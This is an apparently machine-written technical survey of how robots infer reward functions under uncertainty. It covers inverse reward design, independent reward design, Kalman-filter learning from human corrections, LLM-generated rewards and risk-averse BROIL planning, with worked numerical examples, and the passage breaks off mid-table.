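The robot's candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. The paper's example of how this can fail is a reward that is linear in colour. Suppose the robot sees each cell as amounts of red, green and blue, with the target pure yellow (red plus green), the grass pure green and the lava pure red. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, a linear reward must give red, and therefore lava, a value of 1.2. No weights make the target attractive and both grass and lava unattractive. After training without lava, every candidate that fits the training behaviour would give lava a higher value than the target, so the robot would be confident that lava is better, and planning for the worst case would not help.

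Knowledge of the training environment matters just as much. Inverse reward design treats indifference to lava as an oversight because the designer's tests contained no lava. If the robot wrongly believed that the designer had tested it beside lava, it would take the same proxy reward as good evidence that driving over lava is fine. Hadfield-Menell gave AXRP the example of a company that tests its household robots in a warehouse full of mock living rooms. That company has a record of what was in the warehouse, but it is harder to know which environments a designer only had in mind. Designers also choose test environments that bring out what they care about, and the model does not use that choice as evidence.

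The method was limited to small problems by the computation it needs. With the sampled constant, the robot solves a new planning problem for every candidate it considers, so 10,000 steps of a sampling algorithm require about 10,000 planning problems, plus those for the stored proxies. This takes little computation on a small grid, but for a seven-joint arm or a car in traffic, a single planning problem can be slow enough to make the method impractical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested approximate planners or learned shortcuts.

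Finally, the model of the designer allows for random errors, with worse errors being less likely, but not for a systematic bias such as always underrating the harm done to grass. The Lavaland experiments also did not ask people to design rewards. The experimenters drew the proxy uniformly at random in the versions with terrain indicators and chose the numbers themselves in the others. The experiments therefore did not test the assumption that people write proxies that work well in training. It remained untested until later studies asked people to design rewards, one environment at a time.

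## Rewards designed one environment at a time, for a grid robot and a seven-joint arm

A designer who needs one reward function for several environments usually tunes it by trial and error. A heavier penalty for passing close to a vase may correct a robot arm's movement in one kitchen but push the arm towards somebody's head in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment, and the robot infers one posterior over reward functions from all of them. They compared this method, which they call independent design, with joint design, in which the designer looks for a single reward that works in every environment.

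### Multiplying the likelihoods

Each proxy has to produce good behaviour only in its own environment. Ratner and colleagues apply the observation model of inverse reward design to each proxy w̃ᵢ and its environment M̃ᵢ, and multiply the results:

P(w* = w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N, M̃₁, …, M̃_N) ∝ P(w) · Πᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ), with P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ) = exp(β R(ξᵢ; w)) / Zᵢ(w).

Here ξᵢ is the best trajectory in environment i under the proxy written for that environment, R(ξᵢ; w) is that trajectory's reward under the candidate w, and Zᵢ(w) again measures how well the designer could have done with other proxies.

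Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step, and the designer's true weights add −2 for a step on grass and 0 for a step on gravel. The robot knows the step penalty, but for each terrain it considers weights of −2 and 0 equally likely. The designer sets the two terrain weights separately for each of two maps, using sliders that run from −2 to 0. Both maps have a dirt path of six steps and a shortcut of four, which crosses two cells of grass on one map and two cells of gravel on the other. On the grass map the designer sets both sliders to −2, and the robot takes the dirt path. On the gravel map the designer sets both to 0, and the robot takes the shortcut. Each proxy produces the right path on its own map but would produce the wrong one on the other.

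On each map, half of the slider settings lead to one route and half to the other. With β = 1 and alternative proxies chosen uniformly, the posterior is as follows.

| Weights on grass and gravel | Chance of choosing the dirt path on the grass map | Chance of choosing the shortcut on the gravel map | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 77.6% |
| −2 and −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 10.5% |
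| 0 and 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 10.5% |
| 0 and −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.4% |

The mean weights are −1.76 for grass and −0.24 for gravel. On a new map, the robot must choose between a five-step route with three steps on grass and a six-step route with three steps on gravel. Under the mean weights, the routes have rewards of −10.3 and −6.7, so the robot correctly takes the gravel route. Averaging the designer's slider values would give −1 for both terrains and send the robot over the grass. The gravel slider had no effect on the grass map, so its value there was arbitrary and did not affect the likelihood.

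Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the proxies are conditionally independent given the true reward, meaning that the designer writes each proxy from its own environment alone. A designer with a fixed misunderstanding breaks this assumption. In the example, each map changes the odds between two weights by a factor of about 7.4, so one mistake repeated across five maps would change them by a factor of about 22,000.

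To estimate Zᵢ(w), Ratner and colleagues draw proxies at random from a unit hypercube, find the best trajectory in environment i under each, and average exp(β R(ξ; w)) over these trajectories. Their formula omits the term for the candidate's own best behaviour that Hadfield-Menell's thesis includes, so the trajectories do not depend on w and the robot can compute them once. With 1,000 sampled proxies and five environments, the robot solves 5,000 planning problems at the start, plus five for the designer's own proxies. It can then score any number of candidates without further planning.

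The Metropolis algorithm then samples weights from the posterior. It proposes a random change to the current weights and accepts the change if it raises the posterior probability. If the change lowers the probability, the algorithm accepts it with a chance equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. Over a long run, it visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The robot plans with the mean of the sampled weights, so it is risk-neutral.

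### What people did with the sliders

In the grid study, 30 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk tuned terrain weights for a robot that could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. They first tuned weights for each of five maps separately (independent design), then for all five together (joint design). Ratner and colleagues measured regret on 100 new, randomly generated maps. Independent design took less time (p = .04) and led to lower regret (p < .01). Because everyone did the independent task first, any benefit from practice probably favoured joint design.

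The arm study had 60 participants and alternated the order of the two design methods. A simulated Jaco arm with seven degrees of freedom moved around a table, a vase and a person. Participants set four weights, one each for the distance from the arm's end to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. After each change they could run a motion planner to see the new trajectory. Independent design again saved time (p < .01) and reduced regret (p < .0001).

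On average across the two studies, design time fell by 51.4%, regret fell by 69.8%, and ratings of ease rose by 84.6%. The mean ease rating on the grid rose from 2.35 to 5.49, an increase of 134%, so the increase for the arm must have been much smaller, about 36% if 84.6% is a plain average of the two.

The two robots behind these regret figures also differ in how they use the designer's rewards. The robot optimises the proxy literally after joint design but uses a posterior mean after independent design, which could lower regret even if people tuned the sliders no better. Ratner and colleagues therefore gave the joint reward a posterior too. They treated the single proxy as if the designer had written it separately for each environment and multiplied the likelihoods as before. On the grid this lowered the regret of joint design, so inference helped even with one proxy. Independent design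 still had lower regret, both on the grid (p < .001) and on the arm (p < .0001).

That remaining gap must come mostly from the participants. The inference uses only the behaviour that a proxy produces, so someone who got the right trajectory in every environment under both processes would have produced the same posterior both times, apart from sampling error. People evidently came closer to the right trajectories when they could set the sliders separately for each environment.

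In both studies, the experimenters showed participants the right trajectory, which a hidden true reward had generated, and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. This let Ratner and colleagues calculate regret and avoid differences in how people interpreted the task. But the displayed trajectories were perfect demonstrations, from which a robot could have inferred the reward without any sliders. The studies measure how well people can turn a known behaviour into weights. A working designer must also decide what the robot should do, and may decide inconsistently between environments. Ratner and colleagues name the displayed trajectories as a limitation and propose to study independent design "in the wild".

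### When separate design helps less

The feasible reward set of an environment contains every reward function whose best trajectory matches the desired one. The match must be exact on a grid and within a tolerance for an arm. In the example, half of the slider settings are feasible on each map and a quarter are feasible on both. As maps are added, finding one setting for all of them quickly becomes harder than solving each separately. If half of the settings were feasible on each of five maps, independently of the other maps, a person trying settings at random would need about 10 tries to solve the maps separately and about 32 to find one setting for all five.

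In a further grid experiment with 80 people, Ratner and colleagues varied the size of the feasible sets and how much they overlapped. As expected, participants spent less time on maps with larger feasible sets. Independent design reduced regret significantly when the sets were large, but the reduction was smaller and not significant when they were small. Tuning for even one map is hard when few settings fit it. Small sets still led to lower regret overall, because maps with small sets are often more informative, in that a reward that fits one is more likely to be close to the true reward.

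Independent design tended to do better when each map had three or four of the five terrains. With all five, the two processes performed about equally, since the designer had to balance every weight on every map either way. They were also about equal with only two terrains per map, because the trade-offs were trivial. Only the difference in ease ratings remained significant after a strict correction for the many comparisons in this experiment. The differences in time and regret appeared only in the planned comparisons.

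Another 80 people worked with three, five, seven or nine maps. Independent design still gave lower regret and was easier to use, but the time saving was significant only with five maps, the number in the main study. Average savings in these follow-up experiments were 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret, well below the headline figures. Ratner and colleagues wrote that independent design "outperforms" joint design in the preprint's abstract, but that it "compares favorably" in the abstract for the conference proceedings.

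### Lower regret from an ordinary planner

None of the robots in these studies planned cautiously. The gain came from better evidence about the weights and from the inference that combined it, and the planner discarded the remaining uncertainty. In the two-map example, the posterior standard deviation of the grass weight is 0.65, but the robot would choose the same route if it were zero. This approach is practical because a designer can keep an existing motion planner and give it better weights. Ratner and colleagues mention risk-averse planning as an alternative but did not test it, so their results don't show whether caution would have lowered regret further or raised it. They also did not test a terrain missing from every training map, like the lava in Lavaland.

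*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) combines evidence without assigning probabilities. Each piece of feedback defines a feasible set of rewards. The robot keeps the rewards that belong to every set and picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. With regret as the loss, this is minimax regret over the intersection. In the example, the intersection leaves a grass weight between −2 and −1 and a gravel weight between −1 and 0. On the new map, the gravel route can lose at most 1 point compared with the grass route, while the grass route can lose up to 5. The robot again chooses gravel, now with a guaranteed limit on its loss. However, one wrong choice by the designer can exclude the true reward from the intersection, whereas in the Bayesian product it only lowers that reward's probability.

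The product can also fail if the model of the designer is wrong. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. If the robot treats both facts as reliable, every candidate reward makes one of them very improbable. The unnormalised posterior is then low everywhere, and normalising it is likely to give a meaningless result. The paper's alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates behaviour from a random mixture of the two conflicting rewards, finds a reward that explains the mixture, and repeats this to build a distribution. Judged by the true reward, behaviour from any reward in the distribution is no worse than behaviour from the worse of the two originals. The method can still miss the true reward if each original has a different weight wrong. Krasheninnikov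 and colleagues tested it only in a small simulated kitchen, where the desired behaviour was to make dough, which is useful for both cake and toast, and then stop. With their methods, the robot did this more reliably than with simpler ways of combining the rewards, but it sometimes did nothing.

### Several rewards written by machines

Language models can now write many reward functions for the same task, but most systems select one instead of treating them as joint evidence. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers 14 published methods. In most of them, a model proposes reward code, the system trains a policy on each proposal, and the results guide the next round. In one run on a button-pressing task, the Eureka method trained policies on eight rewards. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 89%, and Eureka kept only the best reward for revision. A search step in *RF-Agent*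 (2026) prompts the model to merge high-performing components of several rewards, but the output is still a single reward. *SUN* (2026) divides the work by task stage, and a language model tunes only the current stage's weights.

Some systems measure uncertainty about the rewards they generate. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) samples several reward functions and gives each component an uncertainty score that falls as more samples contain a close match. A component with matches in six of eight samples would score 0.25. The system removes duplicates, tunes unusual components more, and returns one final reward. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) also scores components by similarity, then tunes them separately and adds them with fixed weights. These scores measure how consistently a model writes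 code, so a model that consistently misunderstands the user would appear certain. Neither system passes the uncertainty to the controller.

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines judgements from several language models. Each model writes a function that scores whole robot trajectories, and *PrefCLM* merges the scores for each pair of trajectories using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining degrees of belief that allows for indecision. Suppose one function divides its score 0.8 to 0.2 in favour of trajectory A and another divides it 0.4 to 0.6 in favour of B. If the limit on indecision is 0.5, the combined belief is about 0.63 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.11 undecided. The system then records only that A is better, as it would if the functions had agreed, so the learned reward keeps no direct record of the disagreement. In a study with 10 users, adding their comments to this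 process improved their satisfaction with the robot.

Selecting the reward with the highest benchmark score also treats that score as the true reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors watched simulated humanoids that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards and by rocking in place.

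## An arm corrected by hand that tracks its confidence in each preference

A user standing next to a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) simulates an arm that carries a cup of coffee and is uncertain whether its user minds it passing over a laptop or a table. The reward is a weighted sum of features that measure how much a trajectory interacts with each region. In each round, the arm plans the best trajectory ξ under its estimated weights ŵ, and the user corrects it to ξ_h.

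### A single estimate

The standard learning rule at the time, the Preference Perceptron, compares the features of the two trajectories:

ŵ ← ŵ + α[φ(ξ_h) − φ(ξ)].

If a push lowers the laptop feature, the rule lowers the laptop's weight by an amount that depends on the learning rate α. The rule assumes only that the corrected trajectory is better than the planned one, not necessarily the best possible. If the table is beside the laptop, the same push also moves the arm away from the table, so both weights fall and the arm starts to avoid a table that the user may want it to cross. Because the rule stores only ŵ, the arm has no record that its evidence about the table is weaker.

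Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, derive the same rule from Bayes' theorem. They treat a push as bending the planned trajectory smoothly into the one the user intends. The probability of an intended trajectory rises exponentially with its reward and falls with its squared distance from the plan. With a Gaussian prior of variance α and an approximate normalising constant, the log posterior is

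w·Σ[φ(ξ_h) − φ(ξ)] − ‖w − ŵ₀‖²/(2α) + constant,

where ŵ₀ is the initial estimate and the sum runs over all corrections so far. The perceptron's estimate is the maximum of this function. Losey and colleagues say a full belief over the weights would be ideal, but they keep only the maximum so that the arm can respond in real time.

Under this approximation, the full distribution would have given the arm little information beyond the location of the peak. Each correction adds a term linear in w, which shifts the Gaussian without narrowing it, so the variance is still α after a hundred corrections. To grow more confident, the arm needs a different model of what a correction means.

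A single estimate can still work well while the user is there to push again. In simulations by Losey and colleagues, their rule performed about as well as a more complete offline solution. In a user study with a real seven-joint arm, participants taught the arm to do its task correctly and preferred it to one that did not learn from pushes. Tracking uncertainty matters more once the user has left and can no longer correct mistakes.

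### Corrections as noisy measurements

A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity, such as the position of a spacecraft, from a series of noisy measurements. Losey and O'Malley treat the user's weights as the hidden quantity and the features of the corrected trajectory as the measurement:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + mₜ, with mₜ drawn from N(0, M)

φ(ξ_h) = φ(ξ*(wₜ)) + nₜ, with nₜ drawn from N(0, N).

Here ξ*(w) is the best trajectory under the weights w. The process noise, with covariance M, accounts for users whose preferences drift slightly because they do not know exactly what they want. The observation noise, with covariance N, accounts for imprecise corrections, since an arm with many joints is hard to guide. The second equation assumes that the user aims for the best trajectory, which is a stronger assumption than the perceptron's.

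The filter also needs a matrix H, the derivative of φ(ξ*(w)) with respect to w at the current estimate. H describes how the intended features would change if the user's weights were slightly different. If P is the covariance of the estimate, each correction leads to three calculations:

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

ŵ ← ŵ + K[φ(ξ_h) − φ(ξ)]

P ← (I − KH)(P + M).

The second line is the perceptron's rule with the learning rate replaced by a matrix K, the Kalman gain. The third line updates the arm's uncertainty.

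Suppose the laptop is the only feature, with P = 1, H = 1, N = 0.25 and no process noise. The gain is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so a push that lowers the laptop feature by 0.5 lowers the estimated weight by 0.4. The variance falls to (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2. A second correction has a gain of 0.44 and leaves a variance of 0.11, and a third has a gain of 0.31 and leaves 0.08. Later corrections of the same size therefore change the estimate less. With process noise of 0.05 per round, the variance would level off at about 0.09.

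If the arm's path never comes near the laptop, small changes in the laptop's reward weight do not affect the best trajectory, so H = 0. The gain is then 0, so the arm learns nothing about the laptop from that correction and the variance P stays at 1.

A table feature that responds only weakly to its weight falls between these cases. Let H be 1 for the laptop and 0.2 for the table, with no interaction between them, and suppose that one clumsy push lowers both features by 0.5. The estimates become −0.40 for the laptop and −0.34 for the table, so the arm's best guess is to avoid both. But the standard deviations are 0.45 and 0.93, so the arm has fairly good evidence about the laptop and very little about the table, a difference that the perceptron could not represent.

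For a given H, the covariance P does not depend on which way the user pushes the arm. A push towards the laptop reduces the variance as much as a push away from it, so the arm is as confident after one of each as after two in the same direction. P measures how informative the situations were under the model, so it does not show whether the corrections conflict or whether the features can explain them.

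Because H describes only small changes, it can also miss useful evidence. If the arm has just two possible paths, a slightly different weight usually leaves the best path unchanged, so H is 0 even though a push from one path to the other would reveal a lot. Losey and O'Malley present the extended Kalman filter, which uses H, for clarity, but they ran their simulations with an unscented Kalman filter. The unscented filter finds the best trajectory for several weight vectors spread around ŵ, so it can detect a switch between paths that H misses.

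### Choosing where to receive corrections

The arm can calculate its next covariance before the user touches it, so it can look for situations where a correction would teach it the most. Losey and O'Malley let it vary its starting position or, in a virtual scene, move the laptop and table. It chooses the environment that minimises the Frobenius norm of the next P (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

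Suppose the arm can start beside the laptop (H = 1 for the laptop and 0 for the table), beside the table (the reverse), or between them (0.7 for each). If both weights have variance 1 and the noise is again 0.25, starting beside either object leaves variances of 0.2 and 1, with a norm of 1.02. Starting between them leaves 0.34 for each, with a norm of 0.48, so the arm starts in the middle. If the laptop's weight instead has a variance of only 0.01, starting beside the table gives the lowest norm, 0.20, compared with 0.34 in the middle. The simulated arm likewise started between the two objects when it was equally uncertain about both, and nearer the table when the table was the main unknown.

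The norm includes uncertainty about every weight, even weights that would never change the arm's route. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead selects environments for demonstrations by maximin Bayesian regret, which favours environments where even the best policy under the learner's current beliefs has high expected regret. In a grid example, the method located all the goals and most of the lava squares.

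In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person instead moves the objects in the scene while the robot replays the same motion, until that motion becomes acceptable. Path length and posture stay the same, so they cannot explain the edit. In one test, a laptop that the robot needed to avoid stood next to a cup that it did not. None of the four models learned from the robot's movements alone that the laptop was the one that mattered. When the laptop was moved in the examples instead, a model built on the relations between the gripper and each object learned a feature close to the correct one. Ngui and colleagues generated the examples themselves, so it remains unclear whether ordinary users would edit a scene this way.

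### A cautious controller with 2k + 1 hypotheses

After the user leaves, the arm can use P to plan more carefully. Losey and O'Malley build a small set of reward hypotheses from the estimate and its covariance. For k features, the set contains ŵ itself and the vectors ŵ + sᵢ and ŵ − sᵢ, where sᵢ is the i-th column of the matrix square root of P. This gives 2k + 1 weight vectors, or five for the laptop and table. If P has no off-diagonal entries, each vector other than ŵ changes one weight by one standard deviation. The arm then uses the per-trajectory worst-case rule from the grid experiments, choosing the trajectory whose lowest reward over this set is highest. That lowest reward has a simple form:

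ŵ·φ(ξ) − maxᵢ |sᵢ·φ(ξ)|.

The controller takes the reward under the mean weights and subtracts a penalty for the one source of uncertainty that could lower the reward most. Suppose both weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a route has a feature value of 1 for each region. The penalty is 0.5, although the standard deviation of the route's reward is 0.71 and the loss would be 1.0 if both weights were one standard deviation too high. The controller does not evaluate the case where the user dislikes both regions more than expected. Leaving out such combinations lets the number of hypotheses grow slowly with the number of features. Ten features need 21 vectors, while covering every combination of high and low weights would need 1,024.

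Worst-case planning again needs a reference point, which the feature definitions set here. A trajectory with no laptop or table interaction earns 0 under every hypothesis, so an uncertain arm keeps clear of both. This would change if the designer measured distance from the table instead of closeness to it. With a mean weight of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the worst-case reward would be −0.5 times the distance, so the arm would stay close to the table. Reward designers often use distances, as Ratner and colleagues did for their Jaco arm, so they would need to check which behaviour gives a feature value of zero.

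Losey and O'Malley also define a risk-seeking arm, which maximises the highest reward over the set, and a risk-neutral arm, which plans with ŵ. When uncertainty was low, the risk-averse and risk-seeking plans were almost the same as the risk-neutral one. When the arm was unsure about both the laptop and table regions, the risk-averse plan interacted with them less and the risk-seeking plan interacted with them more. When the arm was confident about the laptop but not the table, the risk-averse plan avoided the table and the risk-seeking plan approached it. Seeking out regions the arm is unsure about may be useful while a user is there to correct it, but is hard to justify after the user leaves.

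### What changes when max and min swap places

The arm in these illustrations solves the worst-case problem in reverse order. It finds the best trajectory under each hypothesis separately, picks the hypothesis whose best reward is lowest, and follows the best trajectory for that hypothesis. Losey and O'Malley reversed the order because trajectory optimisers often get stuck in local optima, and they were concerned that nesting a minimum inside the search would make this worse. The reversed version requires solving only 2k + 1 ordinary planning problems, but it can give a different answer from the original.

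Consider three routes and two hypotheses about the weights.

| Route | Features | Reward if the weights are (1, 0) | Reward if the weights are (0, 1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best available | | 1 | 1 | |

True worst-case planning picks C, which earns 0.4 under either hypothesis. With the order reversed, the best available reward is 1 under each hypothesis, so the arm picks a hypothesis arbitrarily, follows A or B accordingly, and earns 0 if the other hypothesis is correct. The reversed calculation gives a value of 1, although no route guarantees more than 0.4. Reversing the order can never lower the calculated value, so the shortcut may overstate how safe the arm is.

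This can happen with the controller's own hypotheses. If ŵ = (1, 1) and both standard deviations are 1, the five weight vectors are (1, 1), (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0). The worst cases for the three routes are still 0, 0 and 0.4, and the shortcut still leads to A or B. Comparing the five resulting trajectories under all the hypotheses would not fix this, because C is not the best route for any of the weight vectors and so would never be one of those trajectories. Only a planner that considers several hypotheses at once can find a compromise like C.

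The shortcut is exact when one hypothesis gives the lowest reward on every route. This happens when the arm is unsure about only one feature and that feature is never negative, because the lowest weight is then always the worst. The case with a well-understood laptop and an uncertain table comes close to this. With two uncertain, uncorrelated features, the shortcut picks a hypothesis that lowers only one of the weights, so the arm becomes careful about one region and treats the other as if its estimated weight were correct.

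Losey and O'Malley reported quantitative results only for learning. For cautious deployment, they showed example trajectories but did not measure the cautious arm's regret, compare the shortcut with true worst-case planning, or test either on a physical arm.

### Three learners and a biased user

The learning simulations used 48 environments with different starting positions, laptop locations and table locations. One arm learned with the Preference Perceptron and another with the Kalman filter, both in randomly chosen environments. A third used the Kalman filter and chose its own environments. The true weights were +1 and −1, and all three arms started with an estimate of 0 for both. Losey and O'Malley simulated the first two arms 100 times each and the third only once, since its choices involved no randomness.

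The filter assumes that the user produces the best trajectory with some Gaussian noise. The simulated user instead found the point on the arm's path that was furthest from where it should be and moved only that point towards its correct position. Such corrections are consistently too small.

Both filter-based arms reduced the error in their weights and their regret faster than the perceptron did. The perceptron's learning rate in each round was the average diagonal entry of the filter's gain, so it also benefited from a rate that changed as the filter gained confidence. The filter's remaining advantage must come from adjusting the gain to each feature and environment. In a second simulation, the arm started with a good estimate of one weight (0.9 instead of 1) and no knowledge of the table's weight. Choosing environments helped most in this simulation, because the arm could concentrate on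 learning about the table.

For the perceptron and the ordinary filter, Losey and O'Malley calculated regret from the average estimate across runs instead of averaging the regret of each run. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average estimate, so the arm may have done worse in a typical run than the regret curves suggest.

The two measures also don't show whether P was accurate, since both concern only ŵ. In the one-feature example, suppose the true weight is −1 and each correction closes only 30% of the gap between the arm's behaviour and the behaviour the user wants. After three corrections, the estimate is −0.40 and the filter's standard deviation is 0.28, so the true weight is more than two standard deviations away. The estimate is moving in the right direction, but the filter is overconfident because it treats each partial correction as the full change the user wants. A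 controller that considers only weights within one standard deviation of ŵ would not be cautious enough. The simulations therefore support the filter as a way to learn faster, but they don't show whether its confidence is reliable enough for cautious planning.

### Corrections from real users

Recent studies have begun to replace the simulated user with people. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 users. Like the perceptron but unlike the Kalman filter, their method assumes only that a corrected trajectory is better than the one it replaces, not that it is the best possible. It also uses what happened before the user intervened, on the hypothesis that the user saw the robot's behaviour as getting worse. Comparisons after the intervention were particularly useful for inferring the user's goal, and comparisons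 before it were useful for predicting when people would step in. Combining them worked well for both, including for people whose data the model had not seen. However, the learned value functions are point estimates, so they include no measure of confidence.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, compute a posterior over the position the user wants the gripper to reach, not over reward weights. A neural network estimates how likely a person is to intervene at each moment if a given position is the goal. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of goals that make an intervention at the observed time more likely. Timing improved the robot's guess from the start of a correction, but helped little in locating the goal precisely once the correction was complete.

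The closest recent relative of the Kalman filter for reward weights is *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), which combines a push with what the user says. One language model marks the features the user is talking about. Another suggests a change μ in each weight and gives its confidence, which the system converts into a variance σ². For each feature, the update is

ŵ ← ŵ + κ(σ²Δφ + μ), with κ = 1/(Λσ² + 1),

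where Δφ is the change in the feature caused by the push and Λ is the inverse of the prior variance. Suppose Λ = 1, the push changes the feature by −0.5 and the language model suggests a change of −1. If the language model is confident, with σ² = 0.25, the weight changes by −0.9. If it is unsure, with σ² = 4, the weight changes by −0.6, close to the −0.5 that the push alone would produce.

In a simulated arm task, the normalised error in the weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with *QuickLAP*. Language alone did equally well, at 0.043, but the language model was also given how the push had changed the features. Combining pushes and language helped more in a driving study with 15 ordinary users, where *QuickLAP* had a lower error than either pushes alone (p = .040) or language alone (p = .015). This may be because people often gave instructions, such as "move to the right lane",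 that did not correspond to any feature. When twelve expert users corrected a Franka arm, *QuickLAP* and language alone both did better than pushes alone.

*QuickLAP* uses uncertainty to decide how much to learn from each signal, but it does not carry its confidence over from one correction to the next. As in the derivation by Losey and colleagues, the push adds only a linear term, so only the language narrows the posterior. At the next correction, the system resets the prior variance using the features the user mentions. The robot plans with the estimate ŵ alone. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the language model's stated confidence is reasonably accurate, and they describe calibrating it as an open problem.

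## A point robot deciding whether to cross ground of doubtful cost

Most of the robots described so far either planned with the mean of their posterior or guarded against the single worst reward hypothesis. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced BROIL, a method that lets a designer choose a point between the two, for small worlds whose dynamics the robot knows. In 2021, Javed and colleagues extended it to continuous movement as policy gradient BROIL (PG-BROIL). They tested it on a two-joint arm and on a simulated point robot, which must decide whether to drive across a grey area that is probably harmless but might carry a large penalty.

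Both versions look for the policy that maximises the soft-robust objective

λ·E[ψ] + (1 − λ)·CVaR[ψ],

where ψ is the policy's performance under a reward hypothesis drawn from the posterior. At λ = 1 the robot is risk-neutral, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst fraction q of the posterior, which both papers specify through α = 1 − q.

### CVaR as a maximum over a threshold

Optimising CVaR directly looks circular, because the hypotheses in the tail depend on the policy, and the best policy depends on which hypotheses are in the tail. The formula that gave the CVaR of the garden crossing, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, removes the difficulty. It takes the highest value, over all thresholds σ, of

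f(σ) = σ − (1/q)·E[max(0, σ − ψ)].

If σ rises slightly, the first term rises by the same amount, and so does the shortfall σ − ψ, but only under hypotheses where ψ is below σ. The slope of f is therefore 1 − P(ψ < σ)/q. It is positive while those hypotheses have a total probability below q and negative once their total exceeds q, so f peaks where σ reaches the boundary of the worst fraction.

If P is the probability strictly below that boundary, the peak value is

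f(σ) = (1/q)·[ Σ pᵢψᵢ + (q − P)·σ ],

where the sum covers the hypotheses below σ. This is the average over the worst fraction, with the hypothesis at the boundary counted only as far as needed to fill it. The highest value of f is therefore CVaR, for finite samples as well as smooth distributions. Since the robot wants to maximise CVaR and CVaR is itself a maximum, it can search for the policy and σ together.

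### A linear program for small worlds

The 2020 version describes a policy by its occupancies. For each state s and action a, u(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes a in s, with later visits discounted by γ. The return under hypothesis i is then the sum of u(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in u. The occupancies also have to be consistent with the dynamics:

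Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′)·u(s′, a′), with u ≥ 0.

The left side counts visits to s. The right side adds the chance of starting there to the discounted arrivals from every other state and action.

The program has two further kinds of variable, the threshold σ and a shortfall zᵢ for each hypothesis:

maximise λ Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ)[σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢzᵢ], subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0.

Since everything here is linear, standard software can find the best solution. The robot then takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the total for that state. (The appendix to the paper prints a plus sign before the shortfall term in its standard form of the program. With a plus, the program could raise every zᵢ without limit, so an implementation needs the minus sign.)

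Solving a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. Brown, Niekum and Petrik compare this with two hours on a grid of similar size for an earlier method that optimised CVaR over chance events under a known reward. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy for CVaR over chance events generally depends on the history of the run, so a robot that has already had bad luck may need to act differently from one that has not. With an uncertain reward, the expected return under each hypothesis depends only on the occupancies, and a policy that depends only on the current state can produce any feasible set of them. This simplification holds only if the robot learns nothing about the reward while it runs.

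In the main numerical experiment, a factory machine passes through four states as it ages. In each state the controller can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but with a long upper tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown, Niekum and Petrik drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and set α to 0.99, so the tail consisted of the 20 worst. At λ = 1 the controller never replaced anything. At λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes did so in the second and third. Between these extremes, a small loss in average return gave a large improvement in CVaR.

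Twenty samples from a long tail may give a poor estimate of its average. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) illustrates this with two actions, the second of which always has a reward a fixed amount higher than the first. With 1,000 reward samples per action, comparing values at risk identified the better action more often than comparing CVaRs did, and the gap widened as the tails became heavier. The paper's method therefore combines the average with value at risk, and also guards against errors in the sampled distribution. In the paper's experiments, it beat BROIL on average reward and on value at risk at the 5%, 10% and 15% levels. The result for average reward is more informative, because the method optimises value at risk and BROIL does not.

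### Return, or margin over the demonstrator

The performance ψ can be the policy's return under a hypothesis, or that return minus the demonstrator's. Brown, Niekum and Petrik call the difference baseline regret, but "margin" is a clearer name because a higher value is better and the comparison is with the demonstrator, not the best available policy. The robot needs only the demonstrator's average feature counts to calculate the margin, and it can estimate those from recorded runs.

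The choice makes no difference at λ = 1, because subtracting the demonstrator's average return lowers every policy's score equally, but it can matter at any lower λ. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut over two white cells and one red cell or a detour over five white cells, and the demonstrator also drove over five white cells.

| | White −0.9, red −1 | White −0.1, red −1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
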